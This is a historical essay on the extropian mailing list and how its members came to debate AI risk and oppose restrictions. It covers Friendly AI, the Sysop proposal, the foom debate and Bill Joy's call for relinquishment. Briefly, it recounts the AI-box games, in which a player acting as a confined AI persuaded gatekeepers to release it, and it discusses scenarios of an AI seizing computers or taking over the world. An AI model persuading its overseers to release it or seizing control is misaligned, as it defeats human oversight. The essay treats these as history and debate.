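# How libertarian technologist communities came to oppose AI safety restrictions

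## Who were the extropians, and which AI restrictions are in dispute?

The extropians were a circle of libertarian futurists, most of them American, who gathered around a magazine from 1988 and an email list from 1991. They wanted to use science and technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, which made them part of transhumanism, the wider movement to change the human condition through technology. Their politics set them apart within that movement, as most of them expected free individuals and markets to bring about such a future and governments to hinder it. Some people who argued on their list later founded organisations to study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), while others now campaign against restrictions that those organisations favour.

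### The magazine, the list and the institute

Max More grew up in Bristol, England, as Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. He told the journalist Ed Regis that his new surname stood for his goal, "always to improve, never to be static". In 1988 he and another graduate student, Tom W. Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy*. Bell coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) reports that the first printing was 50 copies and that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, subscribed to the extropian mailing list and liked much of the philosophy, but not its politics.

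Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, started the mailing list in 1991. Some accounts, including More's own in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013), credit the Extropy Institute, the non-profit that More and Bell set up. But *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) and *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) both date the Institute to 1992, a year after the list began. When the subject came up on the list in May 2001, More confirmed that "Perry started the Extropians list" (*Diminishing degrees of separation*, More, 2001). Metzger had stopped posting by then. Decades later he helped set up a lobbying group against AI regulation.

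The Institute held its first conference in 1994 in Sunnyvale, California, with the roboticist Hans Moravec as keynote speaker. It closed in 2006. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the Institute's mailing list, thought the list was perhaps the most important thing the Institute ran, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. According to Hughes, thousands of people subscribed over the first decade, and most who considered themselves extropians never met another one in person. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found "a loose association" of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. In a poll of the list in early 2002, more than 80% of respondents were male and more than half were under thirty.

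Much of the original extropian mailing list's early discussion is lost. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, which reprints a 2014 essay by the list member Giulio Prisco, quotes the cryptographer Hal Finney's explanation that the list had "a policy of quasi-secrecy" about its archives. The collection that volunteers now maintain begins in 1996, so for the first five years historians have to rely mostly on the magazine and on members' memories.

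### What the principles implied about state control

Max More published the first version of the extropian principles in 1990 and kept revising them for more than a decade. Four of the principles bear on whether a government may control a technology: spontaneous order, open society, self-direction and practical optimism.

A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone designing it. Market prices are the standard example, and the extropians took the idea largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, presented it as a constraint on transhumanists themselves, who meant to remake the human condition with powerful technologies and had to think about limits on how they pursued that goal. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, used the same idea to criticise central planning. He argued that prices carry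 more information than any person or organisation could gather, so no group of experts can understand and control an economy or a society. He also argued that central command reduces the experimentation and dissent that produce better ideas. Applied to technology, the argument is that an agency deciding in advance which inventions to permit does not know enough to decide well. This does not establish that markets deal with every danger, and More granted that planned and spontaneous orders "have their place".

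More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, told the list in October that the principle of open society would replace that of spontaneous order. The new principle named no economic system. It favoured free speech, freedom to experiment, the rule of law and decentralised power. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, wrote that it was compatible with many social orders, though not with theocratic, authoritarian or totalitarian ones. He also wrote, "More dangerous than bad ideas is the coercive suppression of bad ideas." In an exception that matters for AI companies, he wrote that people in an open society may submit to restrictive rules in clubs, private communities or corporations, provided that they can leave.

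More's wording grew milder with each revision. In 1996 he rejected "central control by self-proclaimed experts", in 1998 *coercive* central control by such experts, and in 2003 coercive control by *insular* ones. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) claimed only that suppressing bad ideas by force "can be as dangerous" as the ideas. Someone who agreed with this last version could support a good deal of regulation that the 1996 version ruled out. In a list post titled *v2.5 vs v3.0*, one subscriber regretted the loss of spontaneous order and called its replacements redundant and boring.

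Self-direction means that individuals run their own lives and answer for the results. More wrote that people who experiment on themselves with drugs or other enhancements should weigh the risks themselves and resist anyone who tries to impose a judgment of what is safe. The opponent named in the 1996 text was "the institutionalized coercion of the State". This argument is strong for a man who takes an untested drug, but weaker when the risk falls on neighbours who never agreed to it, because they too have a claim to direct their own lives. More nevertheless ruled out coercion for "the good of the whole" as well as for a person's own protection, and he did not explain in the principles how to treat an experiment that endangers bystanders.

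Practical optimism, which More had earlier called dynamic optimism, is the rule that people should expect good outcomes and then work to produce them. He contrasted it with passive faith that some outside force, "God, State, or even extraterrestrials", will solve our problems. On this view, inventors should deal with dangers, and appealing to government is a way of avoiding that work. Yet the principles also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", in a sentence that stayed almost unchanged from 1996 to 1998. More did not say who should enforce this caution. He later worked out an answer in his proactionary principle, a rule for weighing the drawbacks of restricting an innovation against those of allowing it.

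Even some people on the list doubted that all these ideas belonged together. "I don't get the conceptual connection of Libertarianism with futuristic technology," Goertzel wrote in a 1996 thread on the principles.

### The cypherpunks and the fight over encryption

The extropians shared members with the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers who wanted to protect privacy by writing encryption software and giving it away. Metzger and Finney were active on both lists. Finney had worked on early versions of PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their email. Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who each proposed a form of digital money before Bitcoin existed, also belonged to both circles. Members argued about how private law might replace state law and about the protocols that would make contracts self-enforcing.

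The formative political fight for these people was over export rules. In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and nobody could export it without a government licence. Phil Zimmermann released PGP in 1991, copies soon reached computers abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996 without charges. Phil Karn, an engineer and cypherpunk, asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook with source code (the human-readable text of a program) printed in it. Officials allowed the book but refused a disk that held the same code. Supporters of PGP took advantage of this distinction by publishing its source code in print, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program.

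Many cypherpunks and extropians concluded that published code is speech and that nobody can recall it. The courts only partly supported the first claim. In 1996 a federal judge in California agreed with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, while a judge in Washington ruled against Karn. An appeals panel upheld Bernstein's victory in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the export rules in 2000 before a final ruling. Another appeals court held that year that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not rule out regulating it. The second claim held up better, since PGP stayed in circulation abroad regardless of the rulings.

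In *Swan song*, his farewell to the cypherpunks list, Metzger (1996) turned the experience into a strategy. He called the release of PGP 2.0 a first shot across the bow of those who wanted to stop them, and he urged his readers to file lawsuits, start companies and above all write code. He told them not to wait for the administration to act, writing "They move FASTER!" He recalled that a lawyer for the National Security Agency had once said his nightmare was strong encryption in every $20 phone, and that Karn had replied, "I believe we have our design specification." The strategy was to distribute a tool so widely that a later ban could not stop its spread. It worked for encryption partly because copying a program costs almost nothing and any home computer can run it. People who had watched it work had some reason to expect the same of other technologies, but that depends on how much each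 one costs and how easily it can be copied.

### The other wing of transhumanism

Transhumanism was never exclusively libertarian. In October 1997 a list member asked for the difference between extropianism and transhumanism in a word or two. Bostrom (1997), in *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, replied that extropianism added the doctrine that "something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing". Anarcho-capitalists want private firms and voluntary contracts to replace the state, including in law and policing. Bostrom wrote that every extropian was therefore a transhumanist, but the reverse did not hold. Early in 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of all political views. *Cosmos Politanism*, a scholarly article on transhumanist ideas of world order, traces this political range back to the interwar years and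 describes both Marxist plans for a world state and anarcho-capitalist plans for a global market.

James Hughes, a sociologist who became the Association's secretary, led the social-democratic wing. In Hughes (2002), *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, he argued that transhumanists should use government to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly shared, and he set out a programme. Its supporters later took the name "technoprogressive". In IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, Hughes recalls that they promoted a universal basic income and worked on how to regulate human genetic engineering. Libertarians were unpersuaded, and the reviewer of Hughes's book in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway* saw no need to graft "old fashioned left-wing social democratic ideology" onto transhumanism.

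The wings agreed more about prohibition than about the state in general. The Association's founders wrote in their Transhumanist Declaration that people were more likely to benefit from technology by embracing it than by trying to ban it. In an accompanying list of questions and answers, they said that a society troubled by unequal access to enhancements should redistribute wealth and leave the technology legal. But they also wrote that it would be tragic if a disaster involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life, and they asked for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", which would have led an extropian of 1996 to ask who would implement them.

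In the 2002 poll, 56% of respondents on the extropian list called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15% chose other political visions, most of which involved a minimal state. Hughes reported these figures as an opponent of the libertarians, but More does not dispute the general picture. He wrote in 2013 that "many and perhaps most" transhumanists were broadly libertarian through the 1990s, and that liberal democrats had since become just as well recognised. Hughes is less reliable on why More softened the principles. He dated the revision to 2000 and attributed it partly to the growing number of non-libertarian voices, but More's own posts point to an earlier date. By September 1996, more than a year before the Association existed, More had already decided to drop spontaneous order as a separate heading, as he told a subscriber (More 1996). At that point he meant to fold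 it, free markets included, into a principle of "self-ownership".

### Three kinds of restriction

The present quarrel concerns three different things that people can do to restrict AI.

Content restrictions limit what an AI system will say or produce for its users. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. The company that runs the system usually sets these restrictions, though a legislature can require them.

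Lab secrecy is a developer's decision to withhold research, model weights or whole models from the public. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and change it. A common form of secrecy is to let customers use a model through a website while keeping its weights on the company's own servers. The opposite approach, called open weights, is to post the weights for download. A company that does this cannot take them back, just as the publishers of PGP could not take back their software.

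Development limits are rules on whether, how fast, or under what conditions powerful AI may be built. An example would be a law requiring a company to pass a safety test before training a larger model.

A person can consistently accept one of these restrictions and reject another. Someone may find a chatbot's refusals patronising and still want a treaty that slows the training of stronger systems. Someone else may be happy for a company to decide what its own product says, as a newspaper decides what it prints, and object only when the state gives the order. Supporters of development limits can disagree about secrecy, because publication helps rivals catch up but outsiders cannot easily check a company that publishes nothing. Anyone who wants content restrictions to hold also has a reason to want a model's weights kept private, because users who have the weights can often train the refusals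 out.

The extropian principles count more clearly against development limits than against content restrictions or lab secrecy. Development limits normally need a state to enforce them, so the objections to coercion and central control apply directly. Content restrictions and lab secrecy are mostly the choices of private firms, which More's exception for voluntary arrangements seems to allow. The extropians' own practice fits this reading, since their list kept its archives half secret. Metzger urged cypherpunks to outrun the government and, in the same message, announced a new list with tight rules on what people could post. He expected some readers to call him a fascist for it, but they could go elsewhere. More's exception depends on that freedom to leave, so it applies less clearly where a handful of companies supply most of the strong AI systems and restrict them in similar ways.

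## How did AI risk become a subject on their mailing lists?

The fear that machines might outgrow human control was older than the extropian list. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Extropians called a similar prospect the Singularity, a term they knew from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and many looked forward to it. Surviving messages from 1996 onwards show how some came to see it as dangerous. They document Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind especially well. At first he wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, but he eventually concluded that a badly designed one would kill everyone.

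### "As fast as possible"

According to New Statesman (2025), Yudkowsky discovered transhumanism through Vinge's fiction and a book by Ed Regis, the journalist who had interviewed Max More. On 18 November 1996, aged 17, he told the list about an essay he had put on the web. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) summarised its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Six weeks later, another subscriber wondered how much patience an AI with an IQ of 1600 would need to "keep from starting Armageddon" out of annoyance with people, and Yudkowsky replied under the heading "Unimaginative extrapolations".

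Others on the list wanted to decide what kind of singularity they should aim for before hurrying towards one. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997), the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg argued that people could determine what kind they got. He listed several, including one in which a small elite leaves everyone else behind and one in which all minds merge. He preferred a "cambrian explosion" of new kinds of beings because, he wrote, "Diversity is FUN!"

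Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, took the same position in November 1998 while explaining his idea of a singleton, a world organised well enough to avoid global waste, such as a destructive race to colonise space. A singleton could contain many independent minds, and its goal could be to let everyone live without coercion. Bostrom noted that Yudkowsky expected the period after the Singularity to take care of itself, but Bostrom thought the outcome "might depend on human choices" made beforehand.

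In December, Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued about whether a superintelligence would be good. Yudkowsky said that nobody yet knows what is objectively moral and that a superintelligence would be better at finding out, so people should leave moral questions to it. Bostrom replied that a very intelligent being might recognise what is good without caring about it, as some intelligent people do, so its makers should build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival.

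Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that programmers would make mistakes in writing down the values, and that those mistakes would "either cancel out or amplify" as the AI developed. A machine told to preserve humans, but given too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive forever and forbid them any relief from boredom. He gave such constraints about a 1% chance of leading to paradise. He also said that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be immoral, and compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert.

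Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that people should climb aboard the truck early and "get into the driver's seat". He admitted that a mistake in the values might end humanity, but thought safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause letting democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other rules. He would put human survival first even if that was slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive".

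In this exchange, Bostrom wanted to design an AI's motives for human safety, and Yudkowsky opposed him. Part of Yudkowsky's objection, that human values are difficult to state without a disastrous error, lasted longer than his conclusion and later became a main reason for thinking AI dangerous. Popular histories still tend to begin the story with Yudkowsky. Evans, in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, traces today's AI risk movement to "a teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list.

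### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that extropians talked too little about what to do now, and that those who did had no resources. He hoped to attract "Internet tycoons" as well as enthusiasts. The aim was still to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". The rules excluded discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, though members could still discuss ethics on the extropian list.

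That September Yudkowsky asked the extropians how their institute had started, in a message whose signature included "Voting for Libertarians" (Yudkowsky, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*). On 1 January 2000 he posted a long strategy document to three lists. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to carry the project out, and on 27 July he founded one, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. The organisation, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, stated its purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" (Timelines, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The founders meant to build superhuman AI themselves, not to restrain other people's work.

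They used "Friendly" in a technical sense, to describe an AI whose goals are designed to be benevolent. When the Singularity Institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, it defined the subject as "goal architectures for benevolence" in an announcement posted by the Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, and said it was starting to promote the subject to others in AI. Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design such goals, that same month and a finished version in June.

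This was a large change from 1998, when Yudkowsky had thought it wrong to build kindness to humans into an AI. No single message records why he changed his mind, but in his posts from these years he often argued that a mind's motives depend on how it was made. Evolution gave humans possessiveness and a taste for power, and an AI would have neither unless somebody put them there. In March 2000 he wrote that humans attach "whole symphonies of emotional tones" to ownership, and that a seed AI (one designed to improve itself) does not. If he was right, an AI's makers had to get its motives right, which is close to what Bostrom had told him. The argument also reassured him, because it removed the usual reasons to expect an AI to turn on its makers. He still thought the work was urgent, and in October 2001 he advised a subscriber to imagine that all useful work had to be finished by 2008.

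### The Sysop

Yudkowsky's most disputed idea on the extropian list was the "Sysop", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer system. He imagined one benevolent superintelligence that controlled the physical world closely enough to stop people from harming each other. People could otherwise do as they liked.

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning on 14 March 2000 in an argument with a member called den Otter. They agreed that nobody could run away from a hostile superintelligence and that the only defence was to become one. Den Otter concluded that individuals should try to upgrade themselves. Yudkowsky replied that if a thousand people did so and then fought it out, each would have a 0.1% chance of winning, far worse than the 30% chance that a trusted Sysop might have of working. The 0.1% applies only if the thousand fight until one is left, and he gave no calculation for the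 30%. Another member, who signed as sayke, wrote that "theocracy might sound nifty" but would not be stable, and thought mutually assured destruction would be better.

In September the argument resumed over a proposed "EarthWeb", a network of people who would watch for technological disasters. Its defender on the list said it would be easier to build than a superintelligence and friendly to human goals by definition. Yudkowsky objected that it could not enforce its decisions as an AI could. But he shared more of the libertarians' distrust of rulers than his critics acknowledged. He wanted an AI in charge instead of a government because he thought control over all matter was "too much power to be entrusted to any human or group of humans", including himself.

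Eugene Leitl doubted that anyone could build the proposed AI. In *Fwd*, Leitl (2000) asked how programmers could guarantee that an AI would keep to its constraints while it grew by many orders of magnitude, and how one piece of code could predict what another would do in every circumstance. He also asked how a single mind could settle disputes between places light-years apart, and how much computing power would be left for everyone else. Without answers, he considered the proposal "hot air". His first question applies to any self-improving AI, and so to Friendly AI as a whole.

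The argument over the political objection peaked in August 2001. A subscriber had described a paradox of libertarianism, that a free society must let its enemies organise and is no longer free if it organises to stop them. Atkins, writing as a director of the Singularity Institute, suggested the Sysop as a technological way out. Everyone under it would be "ABSOLUTELY FREE", he wrote, except to interfere with people who did not want interference. He argued that nanotechnology and AI would one day let any individual wipe out everyone, and asked, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" (Atkins).

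"Stable states are dead states," Sandberg replied on 3 August. He called the Sysop an enlightened despot in a science fiction setting and objected to it with the argument about knowledge that More had used against central planning. A ruler needs accurate information about everybody's preferences. To get it, Sandberg argued, the AI would have to process about as much information as the rest of society combined, and grow whenever society became more complex. Either it would hold growth back, or society would spend most of its resources monitoring itself. He added that no finite computation can identify every threat, so the AI would have to confine people to what it knew to be safe or let some dangers through. Sandberg preferred a messy, evolving society in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. He granted that such a society was hard to analyse, and he did not show that a countermeasure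 would emerge in time if the first disaster could kill everyone.

Atkins compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things from happening without limiting what people build on top of it. He thought the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being it protected, and that it could place copies of itself wherever society spread. He also thought Sandberg had as much of a burden of proof as he did, since surviving the nuclear age so far did not prove that humanity would survive six billion people with far greater powers.

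This reply shows how close the two sides were. The Sysop's one rule, that nobody may use force on an unwilling person, is the rule that libertarians want a minimal state to enforce. They disagreed about whether anyone should have an inescapable monopoly on enforcing it. More's principles allowed restrictive rules where people were free to leave, but Yudkowsky said that even the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough away to escape the Sysop. Critics on the list saw this as a world government, however few laws it had. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* recalls the audience objecting that "benevolent dictator is still dictator" when Yudkowsky gave a talk to about five people at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001.

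At least one extropian took the idea of a planetary authority seriously. In *Political philosophy and abdication*, Corwyn Alambar (2000) complained that the loudest voices on the list were right-wing and confessed to the "heresy" of being an environmentalist. He argued that markets would never stop firms from poisoning air and water, because the cheaper product wins. He proposed layers of government, from local councils up to planetary bodies for global problems.

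In December 2001 Yudkowsky withdrew the name "Sysop Scenario" because people kept misunderstanding it, not because he thought their objections were sound. Robert Bradbury had written of people waiting for an "overlord" to grant favours, and the writer Damien Broderick found the idea offensive under any name. Yudkowsky replied that they were imagining a tribal chief, whereas a nonhuman mind with no wish to boss people about could be as impartial as a law of physics. He added that the Sysop was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", since the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether the world needed one. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," he told the list the same day. His clarification would not have satisfied a libertarian, because it left the choice of the world's political order to a machine.

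### What changed in 2002

Yudkowsky says he believed until late 2002 that an AI project should press on and solve the problem of benevolence along the way. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes how a new understanding of optimisation, the process of steering events towards whatever a goal specifies, led him to re-examine the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. He concluded that, to the extent they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone.

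He argues first that an AI could have any of an enormous number of possible goals, and that people would survive very few of them. He calls this the smallness of the target, and says a designer who does not know how to hit it will almost certainly miss. His second argument is about ignorance. He had earlier argued carefully for tolerating the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, and he now saw that he could do so only because he did not know the rules. He compares the situation to a field that may contain landmines. Clever reasons for stepping on a patch of ground do not affect whether there is a mine under it, so the only safe policy is not to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe".

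He also stopped arguing that if he delayed to work on safety, less careful projects would get there first, an argument he often heard from AI researchers. He decided that being the best available project is no protection if the best is not good enough, or as he put it, "I was not being graded on a curve". His account comes from a memoir written six years later, and it probably makes the change seem more sudden than it was, since he admits to "unspoken doubts" that had been building up.

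Readers of the essay argued over it in ways that anticipated later disputes. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have no influence on the outcome. Vladimir Nesov answered that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad result. Another reader asked whether the same reasoning could hold back almost any powerful technology, even the water-wheel, until someone proved it entirely safe. Yudkowsky could reply that his argument depends on specific claims about AI, chiefly the small target, which do not apply to water-wheels, though this means the argument is only as strong as those claims.

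Yudkowsky still did not advocate government control. In May 2006, three days before the Institute's first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, the scientist Bill Hibbard submitted *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He observed that Yudkowsky insisted on one kind of AI design yet had contempt for regulation to enforce it. Hibbard asked whether the Institute intended to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react" and, if not, who would enforce the design.

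### One winner or many

Hibbard's question rests on the assumption that whoever builds the first superhuman AI could take over the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had known Yudkowsky from the transhumanist message boards, disagreed. Hanson had long taken part in the list's discussions of economic growth. Finney and Hanson (1998) discussed how fast a singularity might come, and Hal Finney warned of "social shear" as some people rushed ahead and others hung back. Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson had started in 2006, and the Institute later collected the posts in a book.

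*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) begins with an imaginary company that Hanson calls UberTool. The company picks tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the right idea, a long head start and skilled people, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became dominant. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key insights. He saw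 no reason to expect a small team of AI minds to manage without such a community.

Yudkowsky thought the difference was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Building a better mouse did not make Engelbart's engineers smarter, but an AI that improves its own design becomes better at making the next improvement. This feedback could put it far ahead of its rivals in a short time, which became known as "foom". He added that an AI that seized badly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

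Hanson granted that some past innovations had produced a single winner. For example, our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. But farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked and others could copy the leaders. Shared standards and firms' need for one another's products also keep any one competitor from getting far ahead. He advised anyone who feared a dominant winner to promote these conditions, so his forecast was also an argument for openness in AI research.

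How far a six-month lead puts a developer ahead depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% better than its nearest rival. If capability doubles every week, six months is 26 doublings, and the leader is about 67 million times better. Copying shrinks the lead in both cases, but rivals have very little time to copy in the second.

A person who expects the second case has reason to want control in place beforehand. Courts, customers and competitors correct mistakes only after they happen, and in this case the first mistake could leave nobody able to correct it. On this view, either one trusted project must finish first, or some authority must stop all the untrusted ones. A person who expects the first case can leave more to ordinary law and competition, because faults will show up while others can still resist the systems that have them, and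 may see an authority strong enough to stop everybody as the greater danger. Sandberg made this connection in 2001, when he told Atkins that the case for a Sysop depended on assuming that certain technologies would be instantly devastating.

But the connection is loose. Gradual growth can still harm bystanders, as pollution does, and so may call for regulation. Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap, yet he did not trust governments in 2000 or, if Hibbard described him fairly, in 2006.

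Neither man had much evidence to work with. Hanson counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth of the world economy, and the two disagreed about which past events were comparable. On the extropian list in November 2010, Samantha Atkins (2010) argued in *Hard Takeoff* that an AI without independence would do what its owners told it, and they might not tell it to improve itself. An economist writing for Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on gradual growth but was surprised that he took superintelligence seriously at all. Yudkowsky was still arguing about the speed of the transition in 2021, by then against an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky, 2021).

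### SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

By the time of the debate, the people most worried about AI had their own forums. The first was SL4, which Yudkowsky opened in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had devised to rank future technologies by how startling people find them. He believed most people could not think clearly about ideas several levels above those they were used to, so he wanted a place where nobody had to start from the basics.

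The new list began on good terms with the old one. The Extropy Institute lent its chat server for SL4's first online meeting in February 2002, and people read both lists and forwarded messages between them. But SL4 had different rules. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as "a 'topic focus' list rather than a 'free speech' list", with moderation to stop members from rehashing the basics.

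*My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by someone who moved from the extropians to SL4, recalls that a central topic was whether superhuman AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the memoirist eventually agreed, though "some remain unconvinced to this day". In 2002 Yudkowsky began to test the idea that people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. He played an AI confined to a text conversation, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. According to Timelines, both gatekeepers that year let him out, as did a third in 2005. Three games between people prove little about machines, but they are some evidence against relying on a gatekeeper to refuse.

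The Institute next tried to address a shortage of recruits. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that it needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book on how to think rationally. According to the memoir, many members accepted that AI was dangerous but could not reason well enough to help. Before the Institute found its programmers, the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005 to 2006 and joined its board of advisors.

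Yudkowsky wrote the material for his book as posts on Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and its common errors. The Institute called LessWrong "a key venue" for recruitment, and many of the Institute's visiting fellows first heard of the Institute there. Newcomers could therefore now learn about AI risk through an interest in rationality, without first encountering the extropians or their politics.

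Members of the extropian list were still arguing about AI in June 2011, under the heading *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* Richard Loosemore thought an AI's motives would be easier to control than those of a human mind copied into a computer. Sandberg, who had called the Sysop a despot ten years earlier, replied that an AI is safe only if its motives fall within a particular subset of all possible motives, and that this was "unlikely to happen by chance".

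## Why did they reject the first calls to stop dangerous technologies?

On 14 March 2000, Yudkowsky was arguing on the extropian list that only a trusted Sysop could protect people from a hostile superintelligence. Meanwhile, other subscribers were discussing a magazine article by Bill Joy, who wanted nobody to build a superintelligence. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had written some of the software that the early internet ran on, so the extropians could not easily dismiss his fear of machines as ignorance. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) described his article that day as "a rare cry of caution" in his industry.

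### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who predicted that people would come to depend on intelligent machines until they could no longer switch them off. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but felt he had to answer the argument.

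Joy's own argument concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included AI. Products of all three might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons required uranium or plutonium and closely guarded information, but these technologies required no rare materials, and knowledge alone might let a small group release an engineered plague. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He expected competition to drive the technologies forward because companies were developing them for profit. He thought that by 2030 computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 might make intelligent robots possible.

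Joy rejected other ways of dealing with the danger. He thought settling space would leave most people behind on Earth, and the settlers might take the problem with them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an "immune system" of nanomachines to defend the biosphere, but Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself. He proposed relinquishment instead, which he defined as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the US decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He admitted that inspectors would have to check companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

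Joy relied on two guesses for the size of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy did not say exactly which research should stop or who would decide. His reason for a ban also makes a ban harder to enforce. If a small group with the right knowledge can cause a catastrophe, a ban has to reach every such group, and ideas that anyone can copy are among the hardest things to ban.

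### The list's first reactions

On 13 March John Clark started a thread on the extropian list, *Luddites are everywhere!* (Clark, 2000). He called the article "pretty standard Luddite stuff", a reference to the English workers who smashed textile machines, and was surprised only that it came from Silicon Valley. Hal Finney thought it was "a one sided polemic" that did not explain the dangers clearly.

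Ken Clements disagreed with both. He found Joy's article very well written and expected it to be "a watershed event", because the public would learn from it that these technologies were real. He accepted much of Joy's forecast but was untroubled by it, and he did not think anyone could stop the technologies. He wrote that self-organising AI would emerge somewhere whether or not people set out to build it, and that *Homo sapiens* would pass away as earlier species had.

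A subscriber who signed as Zero Powers claimed to favour far-out technology as much as anybody on the list, but shared Joy's concern about "significant" dangers and welcomed the debate. Robert Bradbury answered that the dangers were already "very well known" and mentioned a draft policy that senior associates of the Foresight Institute could read. Joy had anticipated this kind of reply, since people kept telling him that experts had already written about the dangers. He objected that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act on it.

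More had not yet read the article, but he offered to pass on questions and criticisms to a private Wired mailing list that included Joy. Elsewhere, Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, urged people to take a serious look because Joy had "reputation capital to burn".

### More's reply

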